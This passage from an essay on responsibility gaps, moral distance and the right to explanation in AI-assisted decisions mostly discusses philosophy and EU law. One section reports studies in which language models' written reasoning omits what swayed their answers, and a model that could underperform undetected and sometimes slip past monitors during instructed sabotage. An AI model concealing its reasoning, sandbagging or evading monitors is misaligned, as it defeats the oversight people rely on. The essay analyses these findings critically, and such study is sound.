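Most of the six types of distance do not require an opaque system. Opacity contributes to distance through complex processes, the type about which Villegas-Galaviz and Martin make their strongest claim. They write that "an insurmountable moral distance problem would appear" if the people who deploy an algorithm cannot comprehend its logic. They reason that people who cannot understand a system are less able to identify, judge and correct its mistakes.

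The claim is easier to assess if we separate opacity from distance. In the table below, a decider counts as close if they deal with the affected person before the decision takes effect.

| | Distant decider | Close decider |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque system** | Amazon's software rates a driver and sends the dismissal by email. The manager cannot follow the rating and never speaks to the driver. | A judge sentences a defendant who is present in court, using a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose workings the judge does not know. |
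| **Transparent system** | A university ranks applicants by a published grade conversion, and nobody reads their files. | A manager applies a written rule about late deliveries, but has to meet the driver before dismissing anyone. |

Distance can exist without opacity. In the university example, anyone can check the conversion, but the Spanish applicant still loses her place. Bauman's officials likewise worked with rules they could read. Milgram's volunteers sat at a generator with the voltage marked on its switches and understood what it was supposed to do. The research behind the argument is therefore about distance, and hardly any of it bears on opacity. A clear rule may even encourage a manager to look no further. If the minimum rating is 4.5 and the driver has 4.4, the manager can fully explain the decision without asking why the ratings were low.

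The judge's case shows that a decider can rely on an opaque system without being very distant from the person affected. She sees the defendant and can hear about a lost job or a dependent child. She does not know whether the score already counts the lost job, so she may give the job loss too much or too little weight. This is a serious handicap, but she can still take the defendant's situation to heart and depart from the score, so the system's opacity does not by itself make moral distance insurmountable.

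Opacity probably matters most when the decider is already distant from the people affected, because a readable reason may be the only information she has about their circumstances. Suppose a manager never meets drivers but can read that the software marked one of them down for six late parcels on a Tuesday. She can ask about that day and may learn that a bridge was closed. If she sees only the words "At Risk", she does not know what to ask about. She could still phone the driver and ask what has been going wrong. If the company gives her neither the time nor the authority to do so, its staffing choice prevents her from overcoming the distance.

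### Whose concern grows weaker

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin say that AI adds to moral distance "because there is no human in the loop". This fits the Amazon case as they describe it and the Uber case as the Dutch authority describes it. But in many AI-mediated decisions a person still decides, such as a caseworker who sees a fraud score on her screen and refuses the claim herself.

Full automation also makes it less clear whose concern has weakened. When software dismisses a driver, nobody decides that case, so the people who might care less are the managers who chose the system. In a large company, they might never have met the driver anyway. Milgram's main comparisons, which moved the victim nearer to the person pressing the switch, are of little help in understanding these managers, who are more like the volunteers who read out the words while someone else gave the shocks. In that role,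 37 out of 40 continued, which is striking, but the result comes from a single version of the experiment, and the person giving the shocks was another human being. Experiments in which people delegate tasks to AI test the point more directly.

The 2023 paper is conceptual and contains no measurements of its own. In her doctoral thesis, *Business Ethics and Ethics of Care in Artificial Intelligence*, Villegas Galaviz (2022) describes AI as "blocking empathy in those who decide". Researchers could test this psychological claim, for instance by giving some managers readable reasons and others only a score, then comparing how they treat the same drivers. The press reports about Amazon describe what happened to drivers, but they do not show that the software made any manager feel less empathy for them.

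Villegas-Galaviz and Martin also grant that distance has benefits, since it can reduce favouritism and help an organisation keep to common standards. In Milgram's version with friends and relatives, volunteers were far more likely to spare someone they knew than a stranger. That is humane in a laboratory, but a welfare officer who did the same would be favouring her friends. An applicant with an unfamiliar accent might well prefer an officer who never meets him. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin recommend care ethics to bring people's circumstances back into view, but they do not say how much distance a fair decision needs. The right amount probably differs by task. A driver facing dismissal needs someone to hear about the closed bridge, whereas a student sitting an exam is usually better off if the marker does not know her name.

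## The view that people remain responsible

Matthias and Sparrow conclude that a machine can harm someone and leave nobody responsible. Many philosophers think this worry is mistaken or exaggerated, but they disagree about why. Some hold that gaps in responsibility are real but much older than AI. Others hold that whenever an AI system does harm, many people are responsible, so the problem is too many candidates. A view from business ethics is that a company is at fault for choosing to use a system it cannot understand, whatever the system then does. Two philosophers at Edinburgh argue that the debate is misdirected, because people often lack knowledge and control of their own actions too. Some of these claims conflict. For example, gaps in responsibility cannot be older than AI if somebody is always responsible.

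### A gap older than AI

In *AI responsibility gap: not new, inevitable, unproblematic* (2025), the philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas accepts that AI sometimes causes harm for which nobody is responsible, but argues that older technologies do too and that this is not a moral reason to avoid using AI. A car accident shows the argument's appeal. If a tyre bursts because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and the car hits a cyclist, the tyre maker, the garage and the driver may all be blameless. People insure against such accidents and try to make better tyres, but they keep using cars.

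This is persuasive about blame, but it does not touch the welfare office's duty to give a claimant its reasons.

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two familiar problems, depending on what kind of agent we take an AI system to be. If only individuals can be responsible, the gap is the problem of many hands. If we drop that restriction, the question becomes whether a collective can be responsible, which philosophers have long asked about companies and states. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions Christian List's bolder proposal that an AI system might itself be responsible in the way an organisation can be.

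Tracing the gap to the older problem of many hands does not close it, because that problem has no generally accepted solution. The connection does suggest where to look for remedies. If the gap comes from dividing work among organisations, a contract that requires one of them to check the payroll records may help more than a more readable model.

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the disagreement is old and trace it to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that we should first find out whether someone is responsible, by asking what they knew and could control, and only then decide whether to hold them responsible. On the usual reading, Strawson reversed the order. He started from the resentment, gratitude and indignation that people feel towards one another, which he called reactive attitudes,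 and treated being responsible as being a proper target for them.

Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by which order they assume:

- Sparrow and Heather Roff, who believe in the gap, put being responsible first.
- Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Johannes Himmelreich also put it first, but Oimann and Tollon count them as sceptics about the gap.
- Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from the practice of holding people responsible, and see no gap.

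They found nobody who starts from the practice and still believes in a gap. The sorting relies on wording, such as whether an author speaks of "control" or of social relations, and some placements are debatable, such as that of Danaher, who argues for a gap in retribution.

Their diagnosis does explain why the two sides so often talk past each other. If a bank manager's software wrongly refuses a loan, a philosopher who puts being responsible first will ask what the manager knew and could control. One who starts from the practice of holding people responsible will ask whether the applicant's resentment of the manager is fitting. They could agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about whether the manager is responsible. For this reason, Oimann and Tollon deny that making a system transparent and tracing every cause would close the gap.

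If responsibility depends on our practice of blaming, a society that started blaming toddlers would seem to make them responsible. Defenders reply that the blame must also be fitting, but they then have to explain what makes it fitting without appealing to knowledge and control. Psychologists have also found that people readily blame robots. Those who base responsibility on people's reactions have to explain why these reactions don't count, and those who base it on capacities have to explain why so many people make the same mistake. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether the gap exists.

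### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, in the sense of answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability because the person need not have done anything wrong.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents may demand an answer and that the driver owes them one. The driver can answer briefly that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident, and the parents may need to hear this from him even if they know it already.

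Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who has reason to take the children to the beach, but cannot, still has reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. A good excuse does not remove the original reason. Kiener applies this to the driver's obligation to keep pedestrians safe, arguing that after the accident, part of the next best thing is to answer for it. He presents this as an inference to the best explanation of the case, not as a proof. David Shoemaker, a leading theorist of responsibility, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so on his view the driver is not answerable.

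A person who is strictly answerable must come forward and show that they took care, and can escape blame by doing so, unlike under strict liability, where taking care is no defence.

With AI, many people meet Kiener's conditions at once. In one example, Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors detect clear conditions, but the sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash, along with any testers, designers and safety consultants whose work contributed. A small contribution may weaken the duty to answer, but does not remove it. The duty also does not shrink as more people contribute, just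 as neither burglar in the safe example is less guilty because there were two of them.

He accepts that this abundance causes its own problem. Nobody has the means to hold all these people answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener may count too many people as answerable. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the harms normally associated with it. That is plausible for a car, since everyone involved knows that cars hit people. In the housing-benefit case, the firm that supplied the payroll records did not know that anyone used them to judge claims, so it is hard to see how it could have been obliged to guard against wrongful refusals. Nobody can tell who contributed to a refusal when opacity hides its cause.

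Kiener also says that answering need not involve a detailed explanation. This suits grieving parents better than it suits someone who has to appeal within a month. People usually ask for answers about administrative decisions because they want to change the result. A caseworker who sincerely tells a claimant "I did my best" has answered in Kiener's sense, but has given the claimant nothing to use in the appeal.

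### Using what one cannot understand

Kirsten Martin, the business ethicist who wrote with Villegas-Galaviz on moral distance, places more responsibility on the companies that design the software. In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019), she argues that designers decide who does what in the decisions that follow, and that what they build is not just a neutral tool. For example, a vendor decides whether a judge sees only a risk score or can also see the factors behind it and correct them. Martin holds designers accountable for the result if their design prevents users from taking responsibility for it.

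By her argument, opacity is a reason to hold the vendor accountable. A vendor that keeps its model secret cannot fairly say that the judge should have spotted the error, because its secrecy stopped the judge from looking. A similar argument applies to the buyer. As Oimann and Tollon report, Himmelreich argues that a military commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of harm by deciding whether to deploy it. A welfare office can likewise control the risk by deciding whether to use its software.

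On a stronger version of this argument, people are to blame for choosing to use a system whose behavior nobody can foresee, because they should at least have known that it was unpredictable. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call this the most obvious reply to Matthias and report the usual answer, which is that as AI systems become safer and more useful, refusing to use any unpredictable system would mean giving up large benefits.

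Medicine supports the answer to some extent. Anaesthetists use drugs whose workings researchers still do not fully understand, and nobody thinks them reckless. They have good evidence of how patients respond, they watch each patient closely, and the alternative is surgery without anaesthetic. Whether it is acceptable to use something one cannot explain therefore depends on what the user tested, what would happen if things went wrong, and what else was available.

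By that standard, some uses of opaque AI are much easier to defend than others. Suppose a bank can choose between an opaque model, under which 3.9% of borrowers default, and a readable scorecard, under which 4.0% do. The opaque model would give the bank one fewer default per thousand loans, but the bank could no longer tell applicants why it refused them. A hospital has a far better reason to use an opaque model if it finds many tumours that doctors miss. Martin's claim about accountability applies to both, because an organisation can owe an account of a reasonable choice. The claim that the choice was culpable fits the bank much better than the hospital.

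### Knowledge, control and the vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant think philosophers have spent too long on whether anyone knew about or controlled what an AI system did. They call knowledge and control a "red herring", because people often lack both when they act themselves. Hunger, tiredness and unnoticed biases influence human choices, and people sincerely give reasons that were not their real ones. Vallor and Vierkant admit that researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate. But if such failings were enough to remove responsibility, people would seldom be responsible for anything.

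They prefer a theory that Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer have developed from Strawson's work. On this theory, responsibility is a skill that people keep up through other people's reactions, much as a mountain biker keeps up the ability to ride. Blame is justified partly because it helps make someone more responsible in future. If I let slip a friend's secret, the friend's anger may make me more careful with the next one, even if I cannot explain why I let it slip.

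This only works on someone whom the reaction can affect. In Vallor and Vierkant's account, vulnerability runs both ways. For example, a patient is vulnerable to the doctor's mistakes, and the doctor is vulnerable to the patient's response because she may feel shame or guilt, or lose her reputation or job. A vulnerability gap exists when there is no identifiable person whom the victim trusted to take care and who is also vulnerable to the victim's response.

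They explain the gap with three versions of a medical error that leaves a patient permanently disabled:

- A doctor misses the correct diagnosis and, even looking back, does not know why. She and the patient both know that she must answer for it. His distress may lead her to check her judgements with a colleague more often.
- A patient uploads test results and an AI system returns the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output but never meets patients, and belongs to a team with engineers and data scientists. None of them has a clear duty to face this patient.
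- One medic invented the system, built it and is the only person who uses it. She too cannot say why it went wrong, but nobody doubts that she must answer to the patient.

The inventor's system is as opaque as the team's, yet her case has no vulnerability gap. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the gap comes from spreading the work among many people, not from opacity. The comparison is good, but it is a thought experiment and depends on readers agreeing with them about the inventor.

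Vallor and Vierkant also discuss an airline desk agent facing an angry, stranded passenger. Software has rebooked the flight and rerouted the luggage, and the agent can do little more than read out what the passenger already sees in the app. Anger at the agent would be unfair and could not improve anything. Vallor and Vierkant consider the agent injured too, because the agent is exposed to the anger but has no power over the decision. A caseworker who has to defend a score she cannot change is in much the same position.

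The vulnerability gap resembles moral distance, but one can exist without the other. A manager might read every dismissed driver's file and lose sleep over it, while the company keeps his name secret. There is little moral distance because he cares about the drivers, but none of them can reach him. Naming a responsible director doesn't close the gap either if the company shields him from everyone the software affects.

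Vallor and Vierkant seem to take the position that Oimann and Tollon found no one had taken, since they start from the practice of holding people responsible and still believe in a gap. They argue that the gap already existed in corporations and bureaucracies, and that AI makes it worse by breaking decisions into pieces, so that no one person intends the whole. This prediction is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than measurements.

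In a 2025 lecture announced by CETEP (2025), an ethics centre in Prague, Vierkant called this invulnerability the most significant responsibility gap in AI. According to the abstract, no human component of an AI system faces vulnerabilities like those of an ordinary responsible person. This is too sweeping, because the inventor did face them and an executive can lose a career over a scandal. Being exposed to blame can also do harm, since a doctor who dreads complaints may order needless tests, and organisations tend to make their least powerful staff deal with the public. Vallor and Vierkant partly allow for this by requiring that reactions be appropriate and reach the right person, but they concede that they have no full solution.

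Calling knowledge and control a red herring is right about answerability but misleading about culpability. The doctor must answer to her patient whether or not she understands her mistake, but whether the patient should also blame her depends on what she could have known and done. Vallor and Vierkant themselves say that blame will depend on further facts.

### What courts and companies do

Institutions usually make someone answer or pay without waiting for philosophers to settle these questions. Jake Moffatt was travelling after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal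 interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

The tribunal held Air Canada negligent but did not name any employee who had been careless. The case also reveals little about opacity, because the airline knew its own refund policy and could have compared the chatbot's answers with it, even without understanding the model that produced them.

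The American company Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that he could sue the company as an agent of the employers, because he alleged that they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him continue with his claim of disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. In June 2026 another ruling let claims against Workday proceed.

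Such rulings show that a vendor cannot count on its customers to bear all the legal risk, which is close to what Martin wanted. They do not establish that the software discriminated. Because a disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, Workday could lose the case even if no one there deserves blame.

At an Australian hearing in October 2026, OpenAI conceded that its response to a breach by one of its AI agents was "not good enough". People at OpenAI planned and carried out that response, so Matthias could accept that they were responsible for it and still deny that anyone was responsible for what the agent did. In Kiener's terms, the company was answering for a harm. Whether the hearing helped to address the vulnerability gap depends on whether the people who spoke for OpenAI could change how it works, and whether the people affected by the breach had any chance to reply to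 them.

These cases count against the idea that opaque AI leaves victims with nobody to turn to. They don't refute the responsibility gap, because its defenders never denied that a court can order compensation or that a company can apologise. Vallor and Vierkant still think the law can bridge only part of the gap. In their example, a self-driving vehicle ploughs through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and fining the manufacturer without blaming any person would not satisfy the survivors or restore public trust. That is probably true of deaths, but less so of a refund or a housing-benefit payment, where many people mainly want the money and a correction.

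### The risk of blaming the wrong person

If an institution can decide who is responsible, it can close any gap by naming someone. Those who believe the gap is real reply that this may be unjust. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) defines responsibility gaps to include both cases in which AI stops us from attributing responsibility to people and cases in which people unfairly bear responsibility for what they could not control. A rule that names someone can therefore solve the first problem while causing the second.

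Suppose a hospital declares that one radiologist is responsible for every result of its diagnostic software. The software reads 400 scans in her eight-hour shift, which leaves her 72 seconds for each. She misses an error she would have caught if she'd had ten minutes. Under this rule, the patient knows whom to complain to, but the rule does not make the radiologist culpable, because she had no fair chance to prevent the harm. The managers who set the pace had a better chance, and the hospital may have drawn attention away from them by naming her.

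It matters whether the person has agreed to the role. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* borrows Danaher's idea of "responsibilization", in which people take on responsibility that would otherwise fall to nobody. Kiener had earlier argued that people in suitable positions can make themselves responsible for harm by declaring that they are. One objection is that a declaration cannot create responsibility where there was none. Kiener now replies that the volunteer was already strictly answerable, along with many others, and by volunteering gives everyone permission to turn to them first. This would solve his dilemma, since choosing a volunteer is not arbitrary.

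The solution works well for a chief executive who accepts the role along with the salary and the power to withdraw the software, but less well for a junior employee who would lose her job if she refused. Even a volunteer takes on only a duty to answer, and an angry public may treat her as guilty anyway. The lorry driver can tell the parents the truth because they are prepared to hear that he was careful. If the hospital's radiologist expects to lose her licence whatever she says, she has a strong reason to say as little as possible, and the patient may never learn about the 72 seconds.

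## The view that explanation restores accountability

The radiologist with 72 seconds per scan cannot fairly answer for the software's mistakes. More time would help her, but it might not be enough. If the software marks a scan as clear and she thinks she sees a tumour, she also needs a way to tell which is right. Kevin Baum and co-authors argued in 2022 that people in her position can choose responsibly only if they have the system's reasons. Other defenders of explanation are more concerned with the person affected by the decision, who now has a right to an explanation under European law.

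### Reasons for the person who decides

Baum and co-authors begin with an automated hiring system that rejects a Black woman because of her race and sex. They want somebody to be blameworthy for this, because the prospect of blame makes people careful and because the applicant should be able to demand an apology from someone. Like Matthias, they think the developers and the employer may have been unable to foresee this result. Baum and co-authors therefore want a manager to make the final decision, with the system only making a recommendation.

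They argue that a manager alone is not enough, because of the epistemic condition. A person may know what they are doing under one description of the act but not under another. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour knows they are turning on the light but could not know they are killing anyone. The manager knows that he is rejecting an applicant. If he justifiably trusts the system and cannot see the grounds for its recommendation, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating, so he is not to blame for that.

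Their other argument concerns cases where the manager and the system disagree. Suppose he has read the applications and placed the woman in his top three, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have found a pattern he missed, such as that people with her mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, he cannot tell which. Baum and co-authors conclude that whatever he decides will be arbitrary, so the unexplained recommendation damages his responsibility for the decision. If he and the system agree, the recommendation is pointless because it changes nothing.

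On this view, a person deciding whether to follow a system's recommendation about a candidate needs a reason explanation, which gives the main considerations that led to the recommendation, which way each one counted and how strongly. They can then see whether they disagree with the facts the system used, for instance because its record of the candidate's work experience is out of date, or with how it counted those facts. An explanation that covers only what would have changed the result is less useful. Suppose they learn that the system would have recommended the candidate if her mother had not bribed a university to admit her. They still do not know whether the bribe counted against the candidate's character or only made her degree worthless as evidence.

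The claim about arbitrariness is too strong. If the company had hired from both lists for some years and found that the system's choices did better in three out of four disagreements, the manager would have a good reason to follow it, much as a patient has reason to trust a specialist. But he could not tell from that record whether this applicant's case was one of the exceptions, and a system could have the same record while discriminating against a small group. The argument about discrimination is therefore stronger.

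On this view, a manager who could have opened the explanation with one click but didn't has no excuse, since he should have known. Baum and co-authors accept that explanations will not always reveal discrimination, especially when a system relies on stand-ins for race such as a postcode. They also accept that a responsibility gap may be tolerable when there is no time for an explanation, such as when a self-driving car is about to crash.

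### Reasons for the person affected

Mark Coeckelbergh defended explanation on different grounds in 2020. He treats responsibility as a relation between the person who acts and the person affected. In his view, someone who makes a decision with AI needs to understand that decision partly because the person affected may ask why they made it and is owed an answer.

An organisation can meet Baum and co-authors' requirements and still fail by this standard. A loan officer might have a full list of reasons on her screen, weigh them conscientiously, and then send the applicant a letter that mentions only "our lending criteria". The two people also need different things from an explanation. The officer has to compare the system's reasons with her own, so she needs to know how much weight the system gave each one. The applicant needs an explanation she can follow, so that she can find out whether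 the bank has made a mistake and what she could do about the refusal.

Coeckelbergh holds that people must still do the explaining, using whatever the software produces. On his view, a caseworker who only reads out a fraud score hasn't answered for the result. This is more demanding than Kiener's view, on which a sincere "I did my best" can count as an answer.

An applicant who receives a good explanation may still have nobody to take it to. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) distinguishes being able to understand the reasons for a government agency's decision from being able to identify the official or institution responsible for it. He calls the two together "scrutability" and regards it as a precondition for accountability, because people cannot review or contest a decision they cannot understand or trace to anyone. On this view, explanation makes accountability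 possible, but someone must still have the power to change the decision.

### A refused loan, explained

An invented loan model shows what an explanation can contain. A bank gives each applicant an income index and a payment-history index, both from 0 to 100, and calculates

score = 0.4 × income index + 0.6 × payment-history index.

It approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income index of 40 and a payment history of 50 scores 16 + 30 = 46, so the bank refuses her.

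One way to explain the refusal is attribution, which divides the difference between her score and some comparison score among the inputs. The average applicant has 50 for income and 60 for payment history, and scores 56. For a formula like this one, each attribution is the weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average:

- Income: 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4
- Payment history: 0.6 × (50 − 60) = −6

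Together they account for the whole 10-point difference. More complex models have no fixed weight for each input, so analysts use methods such as SHAP, which is based on a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages each input's effect over the possible orders.

The other common method is a counterfactual explanation, which tells the applicant what would have led to approval. She needs four more points, and there are many ways to get them:

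| Change | Income index | Payment history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| Raise income only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Raise payment history only | 40 | about 56.7 | 50 |
| Raise both by 4 | 44 | 54 | 50 |

Both methods require someone to make choices that the model does not determine. If the bank compares her with an applicant who was only just approved, at 50 and 50, the attributions become −4 for income and 0 for payment history. The refusal now seems to be entirely about income, although the first explanation attributed more of it to her payments, and both explanations are arithmetically correct. A bank writing a counterfactual letter must also choose which route to approval to mention. Advice to raise her income is of little use if she is a pensioner, and a missed payment may stay on her record for years.

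The explanations also don't justify the weights. Another applicant, with 60 for income and 40 for payment history, scores 48, so the bank refuses him a loan. If the bank weighted the two indices equally, he would score 50 and get the loan. An attribution shows him that his payment history cost him points, but not why payment history should count for more than income. He cannot tell from his letter whether the bank has good evidence from past borrowers for the weights or someone picked two round numbers.

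That argument would not help the woman, because any pair of weights that add up to 1 and give income some importance would leave her score below 50. Her case depends on why she missed the payments. Suppose she missed two of them because her employer paid her wages late, and that without those two her index would be 60 and her score 52. The explanation helps her by directing her to the payment record, but the model does not include the late wages. To get the loan, she has to explain them to someone at the bank who is allowed to take them into account.

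### When the explanation does not match the model

These explanations are at least faithful, meaning they correctly describe how the model reached its result. Faithfulness is easy to achieve with a two-line formula. With a model that has hundreds of inputs and no readable rules, the bank would probably use a post-hoc explanation, whose faithfulness is much harder to guarantee.

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, explains a model's refusal of an applicant by running the model on many altered copies of her data. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most importance to the copies closest to her real data, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. The explanation therefore describes a substitute formula that behaves roughly like the model on data similar to hers.

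Suppose the bank's real model follows the loan formula for most people but refuses anybody whose payment history is below 55. A substitute fitted to a wide range of applicants could easily miss this rule and show that the woman only needs to raise her income index to 50. She could take a second job to reach 50, apply again and be refused again. If the analyst uses only copies very close to her, the model refuses all of them, and the substitute shows that none of the factors affects the decision. LIME's user has to choose the width of the neighbourhood, and the applicant will not know that anyone made this choice.

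A dishonest company could also exploit the method. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that the altered copies often look unlike real people, so a model can detect them. Slack's team built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but applied a harmless rule to the copies. LIME's explanations then showed the harmless rule, so an auditor who relied on them would have cleared a system that discriminated by race.

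The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models when the stakes are high. In a 2019 article she argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model in every case would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for one in ten of them. Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead, which are simple enough for people to follow the actual calculation.

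Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. With well-organised records, such as credit or criminal histories, she says the difference is often small or absent. Many different models can fit such data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The model is about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary risk-scoring program that some judges use.

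That rule is easy to read and easy to object to, since it treats an 18-year-old man with no record as a likely offender because of his age and sex. Rudin's proposal lets the man's lawyer see what is wrong with the rule, though it does not make the rule fair. Her case is weaker for images and free text, where the inputs are pixels or words and a short list of rules rarely works. It is strong for most lending and benefits decisions, which use the kind of records she has in mind. A company that chooses an opaque model for such decisions and then buys software to explain it should have to show the benefit of the extra complexity.

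### Language models that write out their reasoning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to offer what Baum and co-authors ask for. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language, before they answer. If a bank used one to assess applications, the officer could read a written explanation of why it recommended a refusal, but that explanation may leave out what actually changed the answer.

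Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested in 2025 whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer that didn't mention the hint. A loan officer could be misled in the same way if an applicant's postcode changed the recommendation but the written reasons mentioned only irregular income.

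Both models are old now, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the company's GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, reports that Astra's monitorability, or how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra is better able to control what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to do badly in an evaluation, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes get past the company's monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

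OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and found the model less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Still, Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the model's safety documentation on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The article also cites a 2025 paper in which several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

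The design of future models may weaken it further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers". A looped model runs through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between written words. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about a precedent that could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

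None of these tests involved loans or benefits, and a model that can hide sabotage on request will not necessarily hide its reasons for refusing credit. But they undermine the assumption that a fluent list of reasons reflects how the model reached its decision. A bank can run a better check, which does not rely on the model's explanation, by submitting the same application with only the postcode changed and seeing whether the recommendation changes. This shows only whether the inputs someone thought to vary had an effect, so it would not give the officer a complete list of reasons.

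### What European law requires

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in its preamble, while its binding articles use the phrase "meaningful information". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right exists.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic, but the firm answered that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian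 court ruled in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that CK had already received enough information. When she challenged that decision, a Vienna court asked the EU's judges what the firm had to tell her.

The Vienna court had also consulted an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

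The EU judges instead held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. Having a complicated system does not excuse a company from this duty. For a credit profile, the judges suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the loan applicant's letter could meet the standard in a few sentences.

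The judges reasoned that the right exists because people must understand an automated decision before they can give their view of it or contest it, which are rights the GDPR already guarantees. This is close to Coeckelbergh's reasoning, since the explanation is for the person affected. The words "actually applied" also matter for post-hoc methods, because a company that explains a substitute model which behaves differently has not explained the procedure it used. The judgment does not discuss LIME or any other method, so it is still unclear how closely an approximation has to match the procedure used.

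Trade secrets may still limit access, but a company cannot withhold information just by invoking them. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally refused access where a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with EU law. The Austrian court still had to decide CK's own dispute (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), more than five years after the ruling in her favour.

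The judgment requires the bank to explain how its formula treated an applicant, but not to defend the weights of 0.4 and 0.6. It concerns decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the decision significantly affects them. That list includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and recruitment. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the right also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of AI output. In this respect it goes further than the judgment. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so the welfare office would have to give the explanation itself rather than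 send a claimant to its vendor.

It is not entirely clear when the right takes effect. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed this summer. But the postponed rules include the classification of high-risk systems, which applies to the listed uses only from 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 depends on that classification, so the right probably applies formally now but gives people little they can enforce until December 2027. A court could read the two dates differently.

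### Accuracy in place of explanation

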